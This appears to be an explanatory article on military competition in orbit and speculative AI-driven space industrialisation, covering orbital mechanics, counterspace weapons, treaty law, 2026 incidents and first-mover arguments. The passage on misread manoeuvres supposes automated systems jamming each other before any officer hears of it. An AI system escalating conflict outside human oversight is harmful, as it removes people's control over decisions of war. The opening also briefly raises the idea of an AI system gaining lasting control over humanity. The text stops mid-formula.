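# Military competition in space and AI-driven expansion beyond Earth

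## Orbits, weapons, treaties and the ideas the debate rests on

Military competition in space is the contest among states to use satellites in war, protect them, and be able to disable an opponent's. It dates from 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. AI-driven expansion beyond Earth is a newer and more speculative subject. The idea is that advanced artificial intelligence, working through robots, could mine the Moon and the asteroids and build factories there, which could then build more factories without waiting for people to follow. Both subjects raise the question of whether superiority in orbit, or a head start in space industry, could give one state, company or AI system lasting control over the rest of humanity.

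Cheaper rockets have made the question less remote. According to *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, launching a kilogram cost roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy, a rocket from the American company SpaceX. About 15,000 satellites now circle the Earth, according to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026), and SpaceX's internet network, Starlink, makes up about two-thirds of the active ones.

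### Orbits, and why they are hard to leave

A satellite stays up because it is falling around the Earth. It moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as it drops. For a circular orbit, gravity allows only one speed at each height:

v = √(GM / r)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre. The satellite's mass does not appear in the formula, so a shoebox-sized satellite and a space station at the same height move equally fast. A satellite in a higher orbit moves more slowly and takes longer to circle the Earth.

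Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km. They travel at 7 to 8 km per second and circle the Earth in 90 minutes to two hours. A camera there gets a close view but passes over any one place quickly, so unbroken coverage takes many satellites. Geostationary orbit lies 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in 24 hours, matching the Earth's rotation, so it stays above one spot on the ground. A handful of these satellites can watch nearly everything except the polar regions. Medium Earth orbit lies between the two, and the American GPS satellites and other navigation systems fly there.

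Cislunar space lies farther out. *Autonomous Navigation in Cislunar Satellites* (Johnson, 2026) defines it as the region from geostationary height out to the Moon, roughly 384,000 km away. A sphere reaching to the Moon has about 750 times the volume of one reaching to geostationary orbit. The region also contains the Lagrange points, where the pulls of Earth and Moon combine so that a spacecraft can hold its position on little fuel. Spacecraft this far out are much harder to track. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Challenges to Security in Space* (2022) raises the possibility that a state could park reserve satellites in cislunar space and bring them down to lower orbits later.

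A satellite has almost no air to steer against, so it retraces nearly the same path unless it fires its engine. Analysts can correct for small disturbances, such as the faint drag of the upper atmosphere below about 600 km, and anyone with access to radar and telescope data can work out where a satellite will be tomorrow. Reesman and Wilson (2020), of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government, compare a satellite to a train on its tracks. An army can learn when to hide its tanks from an imaging satellite, and a missile crew can learn where to aim to hit one.

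A satellite needs fuel to change its orbit. Engineers measure a manoeuvre by its delta-v, the change in velocity it requires, and a satellite launches with a fixed supply of delta-v. Tilting an orbit takes an especially large share because the engine has to redirect a very high existing speed. Turning the direction of motion through an angle θ requires a delta-v of 2v sin(θ/2). At 7.6 km per second, a tilt of only 10 degrees requires 1.3 km per second, and a satellite whose engine expels gas at 3 km per second would have to burn over a third of its total mass to do it. A 60-degree tilt requires 7.6 km per second, as much as the orbital speed. Reesman and Wilson describe a 2018 launch that put a satellite bound for geostationary orbit into an orbit tilted 17 degrees too far. Correcting the error used up about 40 percent of the satellite's lifetime supply of delta-v.

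Refuelling would loosen this limit. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that China may have refuelled a satellite in orbit in 2025, when two of its satellites docked and undocked, though the Chinese government has not commented. But a tanker also has to burn fuel to match orbits with the satellite it refuels.

Even catching a satellite in the same orbit is awkward. A satellite that speeds up climbs to a higher orbit, where it travels more slowly and falls behind. To catch a target ahead of it, it must brake, drop lower, gain on the target from below and then climb back. Reesman and Wilson worked through the worst case at a height of 500 km, with the target on the opposite side of the Earth. Dropping lower to catch up takes at least about 18 hours, since a bigger braking burn would send the chaser into the atmosphere. Climbing higher and letting the target come round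 takes four hours or more but uses much more fuel. In geostationary orbit the same manoeuvres take days or weeks. But a missile fired from the ground can reach low orbit in under ten minutes and geostationary orbit in under five hours.

An attacker can avoid some of these difficulties by waiting. Two circular orbits at the same height but with different tilts cross at two points, and an attacker can wait to strike at one of them. An attacker that has already moved into the target's orbital plane can choose when to strike, and a target that keeps dodging burns its fuel and stops doing its job.

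### What satellites do for armed forces

Satellites matter in war because of the services they provide to forces on the ground, at sea and in the air, not because militaries fight to hold territory in orbit. The Defense Intelligence Agency describes a few main types of these services.

Surveillance satellites photograph territory and pick up radio and radar emissions, so commanders can find targets and later check what they hit. Navigation satellites broadcast precise timing signals that receivers use to work out their position. Guided bombs, drones and ships use these signals, and so do banks and power grids. Communications satellites carry orders beyond the horizon without cables or towers. Missile-warning satellites are usually the first to detect a rocket launch, which ground radars then confirm.

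That last service connects space to nuclear deterrence. Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Early warning gives leaders time to decide whether an attack is under way. A government that suddenly lost its warning satellites would not know whether they had malfunctioned or a war was starting. 80,000 Hours argues that this uncertainty makes escalation more likely, which seems right, although the size of the effect depends on what other sensors the government still has.

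Civilians and soldiers often use the same satellites, so an attack on a military satellite service can also cut off many civilians.

### Counterspace weapons

A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying space systems. The term covers both truck-mounted jammers and missiles. The most important differences among these weapons are whether the target recovers and whether the attack leaves debris in orbit.

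| Weapon | How it works | Reversible? | Debris? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and spoofing | Radio noise drowns out a signal, or a false signal takes its place | Yes | None |
| Cyberattack | Intruders steal data or send harmful commands, usually through a ground station | Often, but the owner may lose the satellite for good | None directly |
| Lasers and high-power microwaves | A laser dazzles or burns a sensor; microwaves upset or melt electronics | At low power yes, at high power no | Usually none |
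| Co-orbital satellite | It approaches the target, then jams, sprays, grabs or rams it | Depends on the method | Heavy after a high-speed collision |
| Ground-launched missile | It climbs straight to the target and smashes into it | No | Heavy |
| Nuclear detonation | Radiation and electromagnetic effects cripple satellites over a wide region | No | Few fragments, but many dead satellites that cannot steer |

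A downlink jammer overwhelms ground receivers in one area, while an uplink jammer targets the satellite and disrupts service for every user in the satellite's reception area. The intensity of both jamming signals and lasers falls with the square of the distance, so a target ten times farther away receives one percent of the strength. But the attacker never has to come close, and the victim may struggle to tell an attack from accidental interference.

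Reesman and Wilson conclude that, because satellites manoeuvre slowly, an aggressor has a strong incentive to turn to ground-based missiles, jamming, lasers and cyberattack before weapons stationed in orbit. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, which surveys public information on 13 countries, finds that many of them are developing counterspace weapons but that only non-destructive ones have been used in active wars.

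Debris is one reason for the caution. In 2007 China fired a missile at one of its own dead weather satellites, 856 km up. The fragments are still a hazard because the air at that height is too thin to bring them down soon. An intact object at 500 km may come down in about ten years, by the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate, while one near 1,500 km can stay up for more than 10,000. A fragment the size of a coin can destroy a satellite. The Secure World Foundation reports that destructive tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

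If fragments hit satellites often enough, each collision creates fragments that cause more collisions. This is called a debris cascade, or Kessler syndrome, and it would harm the attacker's satellites along with everyone else's. Launch denial means preventing others from reaching or crossing orbit. Conceivable ways to do this include causing a debris cascade and shooting down rockets as they climb.

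### The Outer Space Treaty

The basic law governing outer space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article VI requires each state to authorise and supervise what its private companies do in space, and makes the state internationally responsible for it.

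Article IV deals with weapons in two parts. The first bars the parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in outer space. The second covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, which the parties must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". They may not build military bases, installations or fortifications there, test weapons of any type or hold military manoeuvres, but soldiers may go there to do scientific research.

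A state may not build a fort on the Moon, but Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. For example, a government may lawfully develop space-based interceptors, as long as they carry no nuclear warheads. Interceptors of this kind are orbiting weapons meant to hit ballistic missiles in flight, usually while the missiles' engines are still burning. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out that the treaty also does not ban nuclear missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target. Some analysts, however, take the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes to rule out all weapons in space. In *Conflict and Controversy in the Space Domain*, Duke, a US Marine sergeant who favours American leadership in space, argues instead that conventional weapons are legal even on celestial bodies, which is hard to reconcile with the second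 part of Article IV.

### Energy, growth and lasting power

Near-Earth orbit is valuable mainly because satellites there serve people on the ground. The case for going farther rests on energy and raw materials, which are available there in far larger quantities.

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. At the Earth's distance of 150 million km, that light has spread over a sphere of that radius, and the Earth blocks a disc of it only 6,371 km in radius. Dividing the disc's area by the sphere's gives the Earth's share, about 4.5 × 10^-10, or less than half a billionth. That is still some 1.7 × 10^17 watts, thousands of times the roughly 2 × 10^13 watts humanity uses. The rest passes into empty space. The usual proposal for catching a substantial part of it is a Dyson swarm, a very large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Nobody has built one, and the materials would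 probably have to come from asteroids, moons or whole planets.

People who take such a project seriously think AI could make it feasible. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Today a country that wants more factories needs more workers and engineers, who take about twenty years to raise and train. If AI could do the thinking and robots the manual work, factories could build their own workforce. This could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast because AI and robots can build more robots and factories.

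The pace of expansion depends mainly on the doubling time, which is how long a growing stock of machines or output takes to double. The Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times humanity's present energy use, and growing that much would take only about 44 doublings. That would take eleven centuries at 25 years per doubling, or 44 years at one year per doubling. The faster case assumes that nothing runs short along the way, which is a large assumption.

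Starting early matters more when growth is fast. A first-mover advantage is the gain from starting earlier, apart from any gain from greater size or skill. In the extreme case, it might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. Such a lead would be very hard to achieve, since a state could win every battle in orbit and still face rivals with nuclear submarines, large armies and economies of their own.

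Whether a lead is enough to dominate others depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is cheaper and easier to attack successfully or to defend. The attacker has the advantage against a single expensive satellite on a predictable path, but the defender has it with thousands of cheap satellites and replacements waiting on the ground, at least against weapons that destroy targets one at a time. The balance may differ between low orbit, the Moon and interstellar space.

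A victory in space might also last because of lock-in, which is when a state of affairs, such as who holds power, becomes very hard to reverse. An 80,000 Hours guide describes how this could happen. Small, fast probes could carry instructions for building settlements and more probes, so one burst of launches might settle most of the places anyone will ever settle. The values and institutions sent with the first wave could then persist for an extraordinarily long time, because nobody could overtake the probes or call them back. The guide calls this case very speculative. It depends on machines that can copy themselves unaided in places no one has visited, and on their successors still following the original instructions.

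There are roughly four positions in the debate. Advocates of military superiority want their own state to be able to use orbit freely in wartime and deny it to an enemy, because modern forces fight much worse without satellites. A second group expects whoever first builds self-expanding industry in space to dominate everyone else, since space has far more energy and materials than Earth. A third group thinks the contest will be settled on Earth, where the leading AI systems, chip plants, factories and armies are, before industry in space grows large enough to matter. Advocates of restraint want to hold back from arming and settling space because they fear that a race would bring war or irreversibly set humanity's future before it has had a chance to decide what it wants.

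## The case for seeking military superiority in orbit

Advocates of military superiority in orbit point out that ships and troops on Earth depend on satellites. An American force far from home uses them to find targets, aim weapons and pass orders, and a Chinese force increasingly does the same. If one side loses those services in the first hours of a war, it has to fight with much less information than an enemy that still has them. Advocates conclude that a state must be able to keep its own satellites working and disable its opponent's, and that it must have both abilities before a war begins.

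Shutting off the opponent's satellites is the more contentious demand. Those satellites can guide missiles onto a fleet without interfering with anything in orbit. Spares, armour and backup systems might be enough to cope with the loss of one's own satellites, but they would not stop such an attack. On this view, jamming an enemy reconnaissance satellite counts as defending an aircraft carrier. According to Defense Daily, General Douglas Schiess, now head of the US Space Force, has said he needs to "deny, degrade, disrupt our potential adversaries" so that they cannot attack American forces or the American homeland.

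Finally, satellites are valuable and hard to hide, so an enemy that expects no serious retaliation has good reason to strike them early. Advocates think a visible ability to hit back removes that reason.

### From *Astropolitik* to current doctrine

Everett Dolman, a political scientist who taught strategy to US Air Force officers, made the boldest case for this idea in *Astropolitik* (2002). The British geographer Halford Mackinder had argued that control of the Eurasian interior would bring command of the world, and Dolman gave low Earth orbit the same role. Reaching low orbit takes roughly 9 km per second of delta-v (change in velocity), and continuing to the Moon takes only about 3 more, so he treated low orbit as a strait that all traffic must pass through. He urged the United States to leave the Outer Space Treaty, seize military control of low orbit while nobody could stop it, and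 police it as a benevolent power, keeping it open to peaceful trade.

Dolman argued for lasting control, but the United States never adopted his programme and is still a party to the treaty. The Space Force, founded in 2019, has built its doctrine around a narrower aim. Saltzman (2026), Schiess's predecessor, traced that doctrine's development in *Remarks by CSO Gen. Chance Saltzman*, from a "Theory of Success" in 2023 to a foundational doctrine document in 2025. Under the 2023 theory, the service was to avoid being surprised, make a first strike on American satellites unrewarding, and fight in space without filling it with debris.

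A framework for planners that the Space Force issued in 2025 defines space superiority as enough control for one's own forces to operate at a time and place of their choosing, without prohibitive interference, while denying the same to an adversary. West (2026) notes in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* that space control, the mission of achieving this superiority, includes offensive as well as defensive operations, by means that range from disruption to destruction. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that emphasized the Space Force's attack mission, according to Albon (2026) in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*.

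Superiority in this sense can be local and brief. An admiral may need the enemy's satellites blinded over one stretch of ocean for three days, which does not require control of near-Earth space, let alone the planet. American officials sometimes use grander language, as when Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of maintaining "our dominance" in space, but the doctrine describes how to win a war that is mostly about something on Earth.

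### How China and Russia explain themselves

China's 2019 defence white paper calls outer space a critical domain of international strategic competition and says the country must be able to enter, leave and use it safely. Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine lists other states' intention to place weapons in space among the main external military dangers, alongside missile defences. Since 2008 the two governments have jointly sponsored a draft treaty against placing weapons in space, though it would not restrict the ground-launched missiles and jammers that both possess. By their own account, they are responding to an American threat.

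The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) finds that China has an "explicit intent of surpassing the United States" in military, commercial and civil space. The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, cites intelligence suggesting that China's military probably sees counterspace operations as a way to deter or counter American intervention in a regional conflict.

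The two accounts are compatible. A Chinese planner who expects American satellites to guide carriers into a war over Taiwan has much the same reason to want counterspace weapons as an American planner who worries about Chinese satellites guiding missiles at those carriers. Each can sincerely call the weapons defensive, which makes it hard to settle who started the competition and suggests that neither side will give up the weapons on its own.

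### The balance in 2026

The United States has far more satellites than any other country. *Strategic Trajectories*, Swope's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that by late November 2025 the United States had made over 160 successful launches that year and placed more than 2,000 payloads in orbit, compared with nearly 80 launches and about 250 payloads for China. About 1,700 of the American payloads were Starlink satellites, so one company accounts for most of the gap in payloads. China's totals have still grown substantially since 2015, when it launched 19 rockets and about 40 satellites.

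The Space Force counts 1,506 Chinese payloads now in orbit, and more than 510 Chinese satellites that can gather intelligence with cameras, radar or radio receivers. Swope singles out Yaogan-41, launched into geostationary orbit in 2023, which can watch the Pacific and Indian Oceans continuously. Combined with other Chinese satellites, it might allow China to track car-sized objects across the region. China is aiming for 140 launches in 2026, a 52 percent increase according to the fact sheet. It had completed 37 by the end of June, a pace that would produce 74 for the year, fewer than in 2025.

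Russia is the weaker power, with 17 launches in 2025, down from an average of at least 26 a year between 1995 and 2015. It has less to lose in orbit than the United States, which may help explain why it takes more risks there.

A count of satellites says little about who could disable them. Speaking at a panel in May, recorded in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said that nearly all the 13 countries her organisation surveys have some electronic warfare capability. Only four have ever tested a destructive anti-satellite weapon: the United States first in 1959, the Soviet Union in 1963, China in 2007 and India in 2019. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

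The Space Force says China has an operational missile force for attacking satellites in low orbit, and ground lasers that can damage satellite sensors. In 2013 China also launched an object that peaked at 30,000 km, which suggests it may have a basic ability to reach much higher orbits. Russia has deployed laser weapons with five missile divisions, where they can blind satellites observing its missile movements. It has also put probable anti-satellite prototypes into low orbit in five years since 2017. The latest four went into orbits matching those of American national security satellites.

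The Space Force publishes this list partly to justify its budget, and the list omits American activity. Samson and Brett describe some of that activity. American inspection satellites made close approaches to three Chinese satellites in geostationary orbit during the past year, and the United States and China each have a reusable spaceplane in orbit. Britain and France have practised close approaches with the United States. France, Germany, India and Japan have all started work on "bodyguard" satellites or expressed interest in them. These would escort a valuable spacecraft and could presumably also attack one.

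In actual wars, states have stuck to methods that leave no debris. Samson told reporters that jamming is increasing inside and outside armed conflicts (Breaking Defense, 2026). Iran briefly knocked Starlink users offline with false signals during protests in January 2026. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations by both sides against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025.

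Advocates are right that rivals field these weapons and use some of them routinely. The evidence for fearing a sudden destructive attack is weaker. States have been able to destroy satellites for more than sixty years, and none has destroyed another state's satellite in war. Advocates would correctly reply that no two major space powers have fought a large war against each other in that time.

### The United States acknowledges weapons in orbit

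On September 14, 2026, Meink told a conference in Maryland that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons" capable of defending its forces. No American official had said so before. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that when the host asked for details, Meink replied that the phrase was "very well thought out" and that he would only repeat it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) notes that he did not disclose whether the weapons work by collision or by some less destructive means. The next day Schiess confirmed that Space Force personnel are already operating them.

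West says officials have not disclosed how many weapons there are, where they are, what they do, whether anyone has tested them, or whether they are dedicated weapons or dual-use satellites. Samson guesses that they are jammers, because jammers create no debris and, according to her organisation, Russia and China already have them in orbit. She would not be surprised if they were, but she considers it new for a government to acknowledge something designed as a weapon and placed in space, rather than a satellite that could serve as one.

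*'It was time' to admit US has weapons in orbit* (Novelly, 2026) attributes the disclosure to Russian and Chinese advances. In November, Schiess said that to deter adversaries, a country needs a capability and the will to use it, and the adversaries need to know about the capability (Harper, 2026, *Space Force chief*). He said the decision to speak had gone up to the secretary of war.

The announcement only partly meets that last requirement. Rivals now know that American weapons are in orbit, but they cannot tell which satellites are weapons or what would trigger their use. West understands that the vagueness is meant to stop rivals from working out a counter. But it also gives a Chinese officer watching an American satellite drift closer more reason to assume the worst about it.

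Samson worries that the announcement will backfire. The United States depends on space more than any other country and would lose the most from a war there, and China and Russia can now cite Meink's words to justify their own programmes. Novelly (2026) reports in *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* that other experts thought the disclosure might lead the two countries to act more overtly.

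In August General Stephen Whiting, then head of US Space Command, said American forces need to be able to destroy satellites as well as jam them. The command, which would direct a war in space, has two top priorities for fiscal years 2029 to 2033, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The first is "integrated space fires", meaning coordinated attacks on enemy space systems. The second is finding ways to counter large satellite constellations in low orbit, a response to China's plans for networks of thousands of satellites.

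### A Russian satellite closes in on a commercial one

A test of the argument came five weeks after Meink's speech. The Finnish-American company ICEYE operates radar satellites that work through cloud and darkness, and it openly supplies Ukraine's armed forces with images of Russian airfields, ports and refineries. According to the Space Force, Russia had used a large amount of fuel in May 2026 to move four military satellites, Cosmos 2610 to 2613, close to a Western radar satellite that Ukraine uses. By mid-October Cosmos 2612 was approaching an American-registered one. Li (2026) warned in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon Against a Commercial Satellite?* that Moscow might be betting on a weak Western response to an attack.

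On October 18, a Russian inspector satellite made the closest approach yet to an ICEYE spacecraft, according to Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026). Independent trackers put the gap at hundreds of metres, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru's *В маневрах российского «Космоса-2612» увидели прелюдию к противоспутниковой атаке* (2026), which relayed an American report. In November the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Cosmos-ICEYE Incident* (2026) described widespread concern that Russia might be about to use an anti-satellite weapon.

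Russia had repeatedly warned that "quasi-civilian" satellites used for military purposes may become legitimate targets for retaliation, and in 2025 it told international regulators that it counted European satellites aiding Ukraine's military among them. Schiess interpreted the manoeuvre as a message that Russia has the capability, and as further evidence that the Space Force must be able to defend American satellites.

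Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. Cosmos 2612 approached despite the American disclosure, which counts against the idea that publicising weapons makes rivals cautious. But Meink had promised to defend American forces, not a company's satellite working for Ukraine, so the threat may not have applied. Advocates can also point out that Russia did not strike. One case is not enough to show which reading is right, but it does support a more modest point in Li's commentary, that Western governments need to decide in advance how they would respond to an attack in orbit and say so openly.

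### What AI changes in military space operations

Meink also warned in his September speech of AI-enabled threats that were changing faster than he had thought possible, according to the US Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). Most military uses of AI in orbit, though, just speed up work that people and ordinary software already do, and much of the rest is still a proposal.

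Tracking comes first because every later step depends on it. A radar or telescope observes an object for a few minutes as it passes overhead. Software has to match the sighting to a known object, update that object's orbit and predict where it will be next. The prediction gets less accurate between sightings, and an engine burn can make it useless, so that analysts lose track of the satellite and don't recognize it when it is seen again.

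The workload is growing faster than the number of objects. According to Bajraktari's *AI+ Space*, the number of tracked objects rose from about 25,000 in 2019 to 48,500 in August 2025. Any two objects might collide, so the number of possible pairs rose from about 310 million to nearly 1.2 billion. Simple filters discard most pairs, since many orbits never come near each other, but the rest must be checked repeatedly. Machine learning can help match sightings to objects and detect engine burns sooner. Companies already use AI to improve tracking, but software cannot track a satellite that no sensor has detected. The US military is adding new sensors, including a radar network for distant orbits.

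It is also hard to tell a threat from a routine manoeuvre, and distance alone is a poor guide. At the CSIS panel, Clayton Swope argued that the most alarming sign in low orbit is a satellite that shares another's orbital plane, meaning that both orbits have the same tilt and the same orientation around the Earth. Ordinary communications or imaging satellites have little reason to be there, and changing plane uses a lot of fuel. An operator can save fuel by waiting slightly higher or lower while the Earth's equatorial bulge gradually brings the two orbits into line, but that can take months and does not correct a difference in tilt.

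A program can watch thousands of satellites at once for such patterns and for other oddities, such as a Chinese engine burn Samson mentioned that used about six years' worth of fuel. But a pattern shows only that something is unusual. The same approach could be preparation for an attack, an attempt to photograph the target or a political gesture, depending on what people on the ground intend. Bajraktari lists spotting anomalies among the jobs that AI "must" take on, which suggests that the tools are not yet as capable as the military wants.

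Steering large constellations is the most mature use. Starlink satellites already avoid predicted collisions without a person approving each move, which no staff could do by hand for thousands of spacecraft. The software is mostly conventional automation, and little of it resembles the AI behind current chatbots. Militaries would also like satellites that rearrange themselves after losses or keep moving to frustrate an attacker. The Space Force talks of "maneuver without regret", meaning that operators could move satellites without worrying about fuel, but this depends more on refuelling in orbit than on AI.

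Combining data to find targets on Earth may have the largest effect on a war. Suppose a radar satellite detects an aircraft carrier moving at 30 knots. After an hour, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square km. If analysts can match the radar image with radio signals and photographs and pass the result to a missile crew within ten minutes, the circle is only about 270 square km, which is much easier for a missile's own sensor to search. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay by a factor of six cuts the area by a factor of 36.

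Armies already do some of this. The US military's Maven system combines satellite images with other data and suggests targets, and Bajraktari reports that commercial satellite images have helped Ukraine direct strikes. In a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Whiting listed China's "space-enabled kill chains" (the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it) among novel and unprecedented developments. How much these kill chains rely on AI is not publicly known. If they work as American commanders fear, they strengthen the commanders' case for being able to blind Chinese satellites quickly.

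People may be too slow to make some decisions in orbit. A satellite closing at 10 metres per second from 500 metres away would reach its target in 50 seconds. James (2026) reports in *Saltzman details focus on speed, accepting risk, long-term force design* that Saltzman has called speed a strategic requirement because technology is leaving less time for decisions. So far AI's acknowledged role here is in training, where "red agents" play the enemy against "blue agents" so that Space Force operators can practise. Bajraktari, whose organisation campaigns for American technological leadership, wants AI to assist counterspace operations too. No government has publicly said that it lets software attack a satellite without human approval.

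### Could a misread manoeuvre start a war?

Critics of this programme worry that such systems could escalate a confrontation with each other. American satellites have already moved in to inspect Chinese ones. In a future encounter, Chinese software might detect a shared orbital plane and a shrinking distance, move its satellite away and jam the visitor's radio link. American software might then classify the jamming as the start of an attack and jam something in return. Each step would be a defensible response to the one before it, and the exchange could be over before a senior officer on either side heard about it. The stakes would be much higher if one of the satellites also provided warning of nuclear attack.

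When hostile manoeuvres are rare, even an accurate detection program can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 10,000 manoeuvres is hostile, and that a program catches 99 percent of hostile ones while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. Among 10,000 manoeuvres, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an operator who trusts an alarm will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Training a program to be that accurate is especially hard because nobody has recordings of one satellite attacking another in wartime, so developers have to rely on tests and simulations.

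According to Swope, countries are trying out many new technologies in orbit, most of which may never become weapons, but American analysts find it hard not to conclude that "everything looks like a weapon". An AI system trained on those analysts' judgments would probably share this tendency.

Proponents reply that slowness is dangerous too. A commander who learns of an approach late, from poor data, has to guess under pressure, while one with good tracking may have weeks to ask questions or move a satellite away. Space Forces Space's *Schiess Highlights Need for Advanced Defenses and Real-Time Space Awareness* (2025) presents better awareness and faster decisions as a single need. Proponents can also argue for letting software dodge on its own, since a mistaken dodge wastes only some fuel and service time, while people keep the decision to jam or fire. If one side requires human approval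 for every action and its enemy does not, that side may lose its satellites first.

The reply is convincing about tracking and dodging but weaker about weapons. The argument about a faster enemy also supports dropping the distinction between dodging and firing as soon as a rival seems to have dropped it. Early warning also does little against jamming or a cyberattack, since neither has to begin with a visible approach.

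In the case of Cosmos 2612, the United States knew in May that the Russian satellites had moved, five months before the closest approach. Western governments had plenty of time to decide how they would respond to a Russian attack, but in mid-October Li was still urging them to decide.

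## The case that the first to industrialise space could dominate everyone else

The argument that the first power to industrialise space could dominate everyone else rests on the sunlight that misses the Earth, which belongs to nobody. A party that got far enough ahead in collecting it might end up with more energy than the rest of humanity combined, though for years the contest might look like ordinary business. Control of Earth orbit, by contrast, can help win a war but adds little to the size of anyone's economy.

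### Stone's three contests

Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, describes three successive contests for control of humanity's long-term future. The first is over the Earth, and the likely winner is whoever controls the most powerful superintelligence or masters self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, competition moves to the Sun's energy, which a Dyson swarm would capture. If several parties share the Sun, they compete for the rest of the galaxy, mainly by trying to reach other stars first. Stone guesses that the first contest will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future and the second about 30 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

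The third contest, for the galaxy, gets so little because Stone thinks anyone who wants to win it should first try to win the second, for the Sun. Suppose one party sends a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there, while another stays home and builds one around the Sun. The first party would probably need lasers in the solar system to accelerate the craft, and perhaps to slow it down on arrival. The party that controls the Sun's energy could block those lasers and leave the craft to fly past its destination.

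Stone thinks a small head start could decide the second contest because solar collectors provide the energy to make more collectors. The idea comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which models the dismantling of Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. It assumes that a tenth of the energy goes into throwing rock into space with electromagnetic launchers, that half of the rock is usable, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years. The new collectors beam energy back to the mine, which can then launch rock faster. In the model, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

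Stone prefers mining asteroids, and expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. When a reader asked where the 20-to-60-year estimate came from, Stone conceded that it "comes out of nowhere" in the original argument. The estimate is based mostly on an unpublished reworking of the Mercury model.

A leader would not need a complete swarm. Stone says that even 0.1 percent of one would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but that figure looks too low. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^23 watts, and *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* puts humanity's power consumption in 2019 at 18.35 terawatts, or 1.8 × 10^13 watts. The ratio is about 21 billion. If the collectors convert only a third of the light into useful power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it falls to about 7 billion. That is ten times Stone's figure, so Stone may have dropped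 a zero. The argument holds with either figure, because both would give the leader far more power than everyone on Earth uses.

### Davidson's two claims

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, makes a more cautious argument that he calls Grabbing New Resources. He argues that a country could outgrow the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, by taking things nobody has claimed yet, such as the high seas or, above all, solar energy in space. If it used a temporary lead to take all the resources of the solar system, it would control more than 99.9 percent of everything.

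Davidson's first claim, which is much easier to defend than the second, is that space resources can make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given the United States 90 percent of world output. Without expansion into space, it eventually runs out of things to invent, the others copy what it has, and the lead disappears. But if every country takes a share of the solar system in proportion to its output while the lead lasts, the United States gets 90 percent of the energy. It keeps that share even after the others copy its machines, because there is no unclaimed energy left for them to take.

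The second claim is that seizing resources in space could enlarge a country's lead. This requires the race to be winner-takes-all, and Davidson doesn't try to settle whether it would be. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if the others realise that letting it take everything would leave them helpless. It might get more if it persuaded them that it would respect their sovereignty, or if moving first gave it a large advantage.

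Even the first claim assumes that owners can keep what they take. *Space races*, a mathematical model of competing interstellar settlers, makes the same assumption. Its reasoning is that an owner could use up its resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use more resources than it gained. If that threat works, it also protects small owners from large ones, so an owner with a 90 percent share could keep it but could not take the remaining 10 percent.

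### What a head start is worth

Stone gives enough numbers to work out the value of starting early. Once the feedback loop is running, the first mover's collector area grows about 80-fold in four years. That is about 6.3 doublings, or one roughly every 0.63 years.

This is close to the pace in the Mercury model. Stone has described that model's five-year construction delay as "essentially the doubling time", but the doubling time is about eight months. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm requires about 55 doublings, which take about 36 years in the model, including five years to finish the last collectors. Doubling can take less time than the delay because each square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy to start building hundreds more before the first of those are finished.

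Now suppose two parties build equally good machines and reinvest the same share of their output, but one starts L years before the other. If the doubling time is T, then at any time after both have started,

leader's capacity ÷ rival's capacity = 2^(L/T)

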